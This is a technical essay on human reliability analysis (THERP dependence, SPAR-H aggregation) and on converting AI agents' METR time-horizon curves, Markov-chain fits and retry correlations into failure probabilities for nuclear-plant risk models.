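*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the THERP handbook, represents the steps of a task as a tree. At each step the tree splits into one branch for correct performance and one for an error. Every branch has a conditional probability, the chance of that outcome given what came before. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the products for the paths that end in failure.

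The tree can also include recovery from an error. In one example, a technician takes a backup diesel generator offline for a weekly test and has a 0.01 chance of forgetting to put it back online. An inspector who checks the generator has a 0.1 chance of missing the error. The chance that the generator stays offline after a test is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

*Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* (Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) reports that this tree is no longer widely used. Analysts have gradually moved recovery up to the level of the whole event, where it is easier to lose track of which check could catch which error.

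### Dependence helps in one structure and hurts in another

The inspector may share the technician's assumptions or trust the technician. THERP defines five levels of such dependence. The second column of the table gives a step's error probability after an error in the previous step, where P is the step's error probability on its own. The other columns use P = 0.01.

| Dependence | Error probability after an error | With P = 0.01 | Both of two valves left shut | At least one error in 20 steps |
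|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 1% | 0.01% | 18% |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 6% | 0.06% | 17% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 15% | 0.15% | 16% |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1% |

All five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)P, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. With probability d, the second step repeats the outcome of the first, and otherwise its outcome is independent of the first. After a correct step, the same formulas apply with the probability of success in place of P.

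The valve column extends an example from the handbook, in which an operator must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance and the system works if either is open. Complete dependence makes this system fail 100 times as often as zero dependence. In the 20-step job, where every step must succeed, complete dependence makes failure 18 times less likely. Dependence concentrates errors in fewer attempts, as correlation does in an agent's runs. This leaves more attempts free of errors, but makes a backup more likely to fail when it is needed.

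The whole-job estimate of 1% agrees with the step-by-step calculation only if dependence is complete. Even high dependence gives 10%. Swain and Guttmann put no level between high and complete dependence because it would change the joint error probability very little. This is right for the two valves, where the results for high and complete dependence differ by a factor of two, but for the 20 steps they differ by a factor of ten.

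The formulas also limit how much credit an analyst can give a check. At low dependence, the checker's error probability after an earlier error is at least 5%, however reliable the checker is alone.

Swain and Guttmann recommend measured conditional probabilities where data exist and offer the five levels of dependence for cases without data. In their model, only the immediately preceding step affects the next one, a simplification they acknowledge is not entirely valid. The model also leaves out negative dependence, as when someone takes more care after making a mistake. In a newer NRC model, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

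### SPAR-H applied to parts of an event

SPAR-H is meant for whole events, but its base error rate for actions, 0.001, comes from single steps. Boring and Blackman trace it to THERP entries such as following one written instruction wrongly or choosing the wrong display from several that look alike. Analysts apply this rate to events that may contain dozens of such steps.

Applying SPAR-H to each step creates other problems, starting with time. Suppose a crew has 20 minutes for 12 one-minute actions. For the whole event, time is nominal and the error probability is 0.001. Taken alone, each action has 20 times the time it needs, which counts as extra time and lowers its error probability to 0.0001. The 12 probabilities then add up to 0.0012, but only because the analysis counts the same spare minutes for every action. If each action is rated as having nominal time, the total is 0.012.

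In *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events*, Herberger and Boring (2016) simulated events made up of three tasks. For each task, they drew random levels for SPAR-H's eight factors 5,000 times. They then combined the three tasks' multipliers for each factor in four ways, using the maximum, median, average or product.

In their example for stress, the three tasks have multipliers of 5, 1 and 5. If every other factor is normal, the event's error probability is 0.5% with the maximum or the median, 0.37% with the average and 2.5% with the product. If all three tasks must succeed and their errors are independent, the event fails 1.1% of the time, and none of the four methods gives this result.

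Herberger and Boring found that the median gave results closest to those of the single tasks. Closeness to the single-task results is a doubtful test, because an event that succeeds only if all three tasks succeed should usually fail more often than any one of them. Herberger and Boring conclude that SPAR-H "breaks down if the task level is not carefully controlled", but see no need to revisit existing analyses of whole events.

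Boring and colleagues faced the same problem when they simulated operators working through a loss of power at a nuclear plant. The simulation covered two failure events with about 25 tasks each. The tasks' error probabilities were all close to 0.003 in the first event and 0.004 in the second, so taking the maximum, median or mean gave nearly the same result for each event. If all 25 tasks had to succeed and their errors were independent, the first failure event would occur about 7% of the time and the second about 10%.

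The mean gives the chance that a typical task fails rather than the chance that at least one does. Boring and colleagues note that only some task errors have consequences, and warn that THERP-style dependence corrections would make the event's probability unrealistically high. If most of the 25 errors are harmless, a low figure may be right. But the analyst would then need to identify the tasks whose errors have consequences, because averaging them with harmless ones hides a dangerous step.

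Dividing an event can also make the estimate too low. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) describes a European benchmark exercise from the 1980s in which several teams analysed the same event. Some teams divided it more finely and got lower probabilities, which were unrealistic because the teams had accounted poorly for dependence. In the third round, all the teams received the same task list and event tree.

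Dividing a task into more steps raises the estimated probability of failure when each added step is another chance to fail, and lowers it when the added steps are checks. Suppose an error has a probability of 0.01 and two successive checks each miss one error in ten. If the checks are independent, the probability of an uncorrected error is 0.0001. If there is high dependence between them, each check misses 55% of the errors that reach it, and the probability is 0.003, or 30 times higher.

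### Where one task ends for an agent

The analyst has to decide what counts as one task before choosing a method for an AI agent. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one 1,000-hour task.

In a risk model, those problems are 1,000 demands, each with the failure probability of a one-hour task. If that probability is 1%, about ten answers will be wrong, and the chance that all 1,000 are right is about four in 100,000 if the errors are independent. Neither figure can be calculated from a success rate for 1,000-hour tasks. The number of wrong answers matters if each one does a little harm, and the chance of having none matters if a single wrong answer causes an accident.

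Under METR's rule, debugging a system is a single task when each repair reveals the next problem. The agent's later work depends on what it did and learned earlier, so its success rate on separate one-hour tasks does not predict the result.

The agent's setup can also move the boundary. If an agent starts fresh at every alarm in a plant, each alarm is a separate demand. If it keeps its history from one alarm to the next, a mistaken belief can carry over, and the demands are no longer independent.

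### Success rates for whole tasks and for steps

The simplest method is to run the whole task many times and count the failures. The failure rate then reflects recovery, dependence between steps and actions nobody planned for. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, an analyst needs 299 independent runs without a failure. The runs must resemble the real task. The analyst also cannot tell from the failure rate which step to improve or what would happen if one step changed.

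Multiplying step success rates saves data only if the same steps also occur in other tasks that someone has already tested. For a 20-step task to fail less than 1% of the time, each step must fail less than about 0.05% of the time. Showing this takes about 5,960 steps without an error. At 20 steps per run, that is 299 runs, the same number needed to test the task as a whole.

It also assumes that each step is as likely to succeed in the full task as it is alone, and that any error makes the whole task fail. GPT-5.5 passed 73% of the 20-segment chains in APIFlow-Bench, compared with the 35% predicted from its results on single segments.

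Quantifying a task step by step also misses harmful actions outside the listed steps. Boring and Joe point out that analysts find it easier to identify steps an operator might skip than extra actions an operator might take. An agent with a command line can take an enormous range of extra actions. Whole-task runs include some of them, though rare ones may not appear in a few hundred runs.

### A Markov chain fitted to runs

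A Markov chain falls between the two approaches. It describes a run as a series of moves between a few states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The next table shows an invented agent that is either working normally or stuck. Each row gives the probabilities for the next step.

| Current state | Working | Stuck | Finished correctly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 84% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
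| Stuck | 20% | 75% | 0% | 5% |

Let w be the chance of eventual success from the working state and c the chance from the stuck state. Then

w = 0.10 + 0.84w + 0.05c and c = 0.20w + 0.75c.

The second equation gives c = 0.8w, and the first then gives w = 0.83. The agent therefore fails 17% of the time if it has unlimited steps.

For any number of states, let Q be the matrix of moves between unfinished states and R the list of chances of finishing correctly from each. The chance of success within n steps is

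(I − Qⁿ)(I − Q)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. With a limit of 20 steps, the example agent succeeds 73% of the time, so the limit costs it ten percentage points. The analyst can also test a change before making it. If a monitor doubled the chance of moving from stuck back to working, from 20% to 40% per step, eventual success would rise to 87%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes software that builds such a chain from records of an agent's runs. It groups steps into states by features such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step is a retry, then counts the moves between states. Two tests check how well the chain fits the runs. The first compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps in successful runs. The second checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next move once the current state is known. In 15 simulated sets of runs where the previous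 state did help, the first test detected the poor fit in none and the second in all 15.

The software was then fitted to 200 runs from each of seven simulated agents. Its predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of those observed in 200 new runs from each agent, at every step limit. But a Markov chain had generated all these runs, so the result does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

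An error of five points is also too large for an analyst who needs to know whether an agent fails 1% or 0.1% of the time. The software makes small probabilities harder to estimate by adding one to every count so that no move has a probability of zero. With five states and two endings, a state that the agent visited 93 times without failing still gets a failure probability of 1/100 per visit.

The states may also leave out differences that affect the chance of success. In a record of tool calls, the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from the wrong person would look much like one waiting for the right person. A chain that put both in a single "waiting" state would give them the same chance of success. THERP's dependence model has a similar weakness, because it considers only the preceding step.

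### A second run as a backup

Dependence between whole runs has the same two effects as dependence between steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when runs share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the formulas for independent runs give a lower bound on pass^k and an upper bound on pass@k.

GPT-5 always solves roughly a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, never solves another third and has mixed results on the rest. This split gives an idea of the size of the effect. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a first run fails 50% of the time, but a second run on the same task fails 83% of the time if the first failed. In THERP's formula this corresponds to d = 0.67, between high and complete dependence. An analyst who treated the second run as an independent backup would estimate a 25% chance that both fail, when the chance is about 42%.

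## From a time-horizon curve to a failure probability per demand

An analyst who cannot test an agent on the plant's own task may still have the agent's time-horizon curve. Converting that curve to a failure probability takes one line of arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on the formula chosen.

### One conversion with three curves

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, and the plant needs it for a job that takes a skilled person 15 minutes. The job's length t is 15/300, or 0.05, of the horizon h. The analyst can put this ratio into the curve used by Ord, METR or Hamilton.

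- Exponential: the failure probability is 1 − 2^(−t/h) = 1 − 2^(−0.05), or 3.4%.
- Log-logistic with slope 0.8: the odds of failure are (t/h)^β = 0.05^0.8 = 0.091. The failure probability is 0.091/1.091, or 8.3%.
- Weibull with shape 0.6: the failure probability is 1 − 2^(−(t/h)^κ). Since 0.05^0.6 is 0.166, this is 1 − 2^(−0.166), or 10.9%.

Zhao uses this slope as an illustration, and Ord finds that AI models cluster around this shape value. The next table repeats the calculation for other task lengths.

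| Job length | Exponential | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 15 minutes | 3.4% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| 2.5 hours | 29.3% | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 75.0% | 63.5% | 65.0% |

Between 2.5 and 10 hours, the log-logistic and Weibull curves differ by at most about 1.5 percentage points. At one minute, the Weibull gives more than twice the log-logistic's failure probability. A tester would need about 8,000 independent ten-hour tasks or 1,000 independent 15-minute tasks to have an 80% chance of telling the curves apart at the 5% significance level. METR's suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. In practice the test is harder, because the tester has to estimate the slope and the shape from the same data. For failure rates near 0.01%, Hamilton estimates that a tester would need more than 10,000 tasks.

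The exponential curve differs from the other two by at least seven percentage points at 2.5 hours and ten points at ten hours, so ordinary data can provide evidence against it. Hamilton's fits did provide such evidence, which makes 3.4% the optimistic end of the range.

The curves also give different results when the analyst starts from a required reliability. This agent's 99% horizon is 4.4 minutes on the exponential, 58 seconds on the log-logistic and 16 seconds on the Weibull.

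### How uncertain the high-reliability end is

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Such tasks are harder to design, and human completion times on them are harder to measure reliably. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. In a set of 100 tasks, one task with a faulty scoring script would produce a 1% failure rate by itself. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the others, but an analyst cannot get its current value from the trend alone.

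A few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole fitted curve, because the fitting method penalises a failure heavily where the curve predicts near-certain success. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change could only improve the model's record, yet the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Log-logistic curves through the two pairs of horizons give a 15-minute task a failure probability of about 9% before the change and 3% after it.

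One of Barry's alternative curves multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so the failure probability never drops below 0.5%. Barry took the figure loosely from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once per 100 to 200 attempts. For the hypothetical agent, this change raises the failure probability at one minute from 1.0% to 1.5% and barely affects the 15-minute figure. For a task of a few seconds, the 0.5% floor would account for most of the estimated failure probability.

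Changing the curve raised some recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the curve, because that choice often doubles or halves a horizon.

In the model from Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), the 80% horizon for a task picked at random is about ten times shorter than the horizon for a task of average difficulty, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. An analyst who does not know how hard the job will be for the agent needs the horizon for a random task.

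Moss at first described METR's published figure as the horizon for an average task. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's fit pools all the runs on tasks of each length, so the figure is closer to the horizon for a random task. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

Kwa compared the estimates for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is close to the hypothetical agent's. The table pairs each 80% horizon with a 50% horizon of five hours and uses the log-logistic curve through the two points.

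| Estimate | 80% horizon | Slope β | Failure on the 15-minute job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss, random task | 5 minutes | 0.34 | 27% |
| METR's published fit | 42 minutes | 0.71 | 11% |
| Barry's own model, about twice METR's figure | 84 minutes | 1.09 | 4% |
| Moss, task of average difficulty | 110 minutes | 1.38 | 2% |

The 2% estimate is relevant only if the analyst knows that the job has average difficulty. The other three estimates describe a random task, or nearly so, but still differ by a factor of seven. Errors in the human completion times may account for much of that gap.

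### Random and systematic failures

A 10% failure probability can mean that the agent fails every task one time in ten, or that it always fails one task in ten and never fails the rest. Suppose the plant gives the agent the same job 20 times a year. If failures are random, the plant should expect about two a year. If they are systematic, the agent fails either all 20 times or never, and the 10% is only the analyst's probability that this is a job the agent always fails. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but a second attempt would fix nine in ten of the random failures and none of the systematic ones.

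METR says its own tasks fall somewhere in between. In the analysis that Zhao cites, the preprint *The reliability gap* (October 2026), Alfredo Merlet Echavarría estimates that the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon.

For the hypothetical agent, that length is just over two hours. The log-logistic curve gives a single run about a 67% chance of success at that length. If every two-hour task were equally hard, four runs would all succeed 20% of the time instead of 50%. The agent must therefore succeed almost every time on many of these tasks and fail almost every time on many others.

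Zhao's rule for pairs of runs makes it possible to estimate what a second run is worth on the 15-minute job. The chance that both runs succeed equals the single-run success rate on a task 2^(1/κ_w) times as long. With 1/κ_w at 0.45, Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, the longer task takes 20.5 minutes and its success rate is 89.5%. The chance that both runs fail is then

1 − 2 × 0.9166 + 0.8954 = 6.2%.

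The table repeats this for other assumptions, always with the log-logistic curve and its 8.3% failure rate for one run.

| Assumption about two runs of the job | Both fail | Second fails if the first failed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all tasks equally hard | 0.7% | 8% |
| Tasks differ, constant hazard within each | 3.0% | 36% |
| Merlet Echavarría's ratio (1/κ_w = 0.62) | 5.3% | 64% |
| Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 (1/κ_w = 0.45) | 6.2% | 75% |
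| Every task always or never fails | 8.3% | 100% |

A risk model that treated a second run as an independent backup would underestimate the chance that both runs fail by a factor of eight to nine, if either of the measured ratios applies. These ratios come mostly from longer tasks, so the true factor for a 15-minute job could be larger or smaller.

Systematic failures would do less damage if the agent could predict which tasks it would fail and pass them to a person. The Princeton researchers found that recent models state their overall confidence more accurately than earlier ones but have barely improved at telling their successes from their failures.

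### Harm, real work and the budget

Benchmarks usually record a failure whether an agent gives up or takes a damaging action. The difference matters more as agents gain access to working systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that agents already modify code and manage databases on their own, which makes their failures serious.

Suppose the agent has the 8.3% failure rate and the crew recovers from nine in ten cases in which the agent visibly gives up. If 90% of the failures are of this kind and the rest are harmful actions that nobody can undo, the probability of harm is 1.6%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 7.6%. The horizon curve is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to read records of failed runs to find the proportions.

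Conditions at the plant will also differ from those in the tests. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economic work and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

Ramez Naam calculated from company data that 80% horizons at work were 33 to 41 times shorter than METR's trend implied. If the five-hour horizon shrank by the same factors, the log-logistic curve would give a failure probability of 60% to 64% on the 15-minute job. Newer models will not necessarily close this gap. The Princeton team tested agents with reworded instructions and deliberate tool faults, and its post *New Paper* reports that reliability improved only modestly over 18 months while accuracy improved substantially.

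The curve also depends on the budget that METR allowed. If the plant sets a token cap that cuts off 19% of the runs that would have succeeded, as in the earlier example, the NRC's formula gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.917 × 0.81, or 26%.

### Time horizons in published risk models

Published models of AI risk use success rates indirectly and make almost no use of time horizons. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. They measure AI ability with two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rank the Cybench exercises by difficulty using "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has no equally reliable measure, so they rank its tasks with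 the help of a language model. The calculation has four steps.

1. They convert a benchmark score into the hardest task the AI can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of Cybench, which they translated into the ability to do one particular exercise and all easier ones.
2. Experts estimate how likely an attacker with such an AI is to succeed at each step of an attack, such as gaining entry to a network. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. Each estimate assumes that the previous step succeeded.
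3. The model multiplies the probabilities of the steps and combines the result with the number of attackers, their attempts per year and the damage per attack.
4. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which produces a distribution of expected annual damage.

Human time is therefore used only to rank difficulty, and human or simulated experts estimate how AI changes an attacker's chances. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier used the same approach for a single step of an attack. The approach takes a lot of work because one attack scenario needs 50 estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues had nine experts for one scenario and used a language model to simulate experts for the others. In the scenario where they could compare the two, the human experts' estimates implied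 a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' estimates did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

In these models, the AI's success causes the harm, so a cautious analyst assumes a high success rate, whereas the plant analyst has to assume a low one. A curve that is conservative for one purpose can be optimistic for the other. Compared with the exponential, the Weibull gives more failures on short jobs but also more successes on long attacks.

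*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) comes closer to a conversion, suggesting that horizons can inform an estimate of an agent's success rate per step once an analyst has matched them to the decisions in a particular task. Suppose the hypothetical agent makes one decision for every three minutes of human time. A five-hour task then contains 100 decisions, and a 50% success rate on the task implies a 99.3% success rate per decision. The 15-minute job has five decisions and a failure probability of 3.4%. This matches the exponential result because both calculations assume that the chance of failure stays constant throughout the task.

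*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the growth rate of METR's time horizons as a numerical input, but not the horizons themselves. Its baseline rate of 1.93 per year corresponds to a doubling every 131 days. The paper models how fast AI might accelerate its own development, which does not require the probability that an agent fails a given task.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and that they do not measure how likely it is to be used or what the consequences would be. It also finds that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated.

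### A procedure that gives a range

An analyst who still needs a number from a horizon curve could work as follows.

1. Define the job, the deadline and what counts as failure. Estimate how long the job would take a skilled newcomer, to match METR's human times. If the plant's engineer needs 15 minutes but a newcomer would need an hour, the log-logistic curve gives 22% instead of 8.3%.
2. Use an interval for the 50% horizon. A factor of two each way turns five hours into 2.5 to 10 hours.
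3. Calculate the failure probability at both ends with all three curves. For the 15-minute job, the results run from 1.7% (exponential, ten hours) to 16% (Weibull, 2.5 hours). Also try a range of slopes. A slope shared by all AI models is a sensible central choice, since Barry found that it predicted unseen tasks best.
4. Compare the results with the agent's record on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so an analyst can pool all the tasks in that range. If the agent failed four of 60 such tasks, with one run each, the 95% interval is about 2% to 16%. This check needs no curve, but it treats the tasks as independent.
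5. Adjust for the plant's token or time limit, and widen the range for the move from tests to real work.
6. Give a second run only as much credit as repeated runs on similar tasks support.
7. Divide the failures into those that leave the crew able to take over and those that do harm directly, and enter them in the fault tree as separate events.
8. Carry both ends of the range through the risk calculation.

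The hypothetical agent's failure probability on the 15-minute job is roughly 2% to 27%, even if the plant's conditions match the tests and a newcomer would take no longer than that. The upper end comes from Moss's horizon for a random task. In the first section's example, a crew that fails one time in 20 leads to one accident in 100,000 years. With the agent in the crew's place, the same calculation gives one accident in about 19,000 to 250,000 years, so the analyst could not say whether the agent was safer.

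Testing the agent on the plant's simulator would answer the question better than refining the curve. If the agent completed 59 independently chosen versions of the job without a failure, the analyst could be 95% confident that its failure probability was below the crew's 5%. The versions should vary as much as real demands do, because 59 runs of one version could miss a systematic failure on another. An agent with a true failure probability of 2% would have only a 30% chance of passing this test, so the analyst should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.
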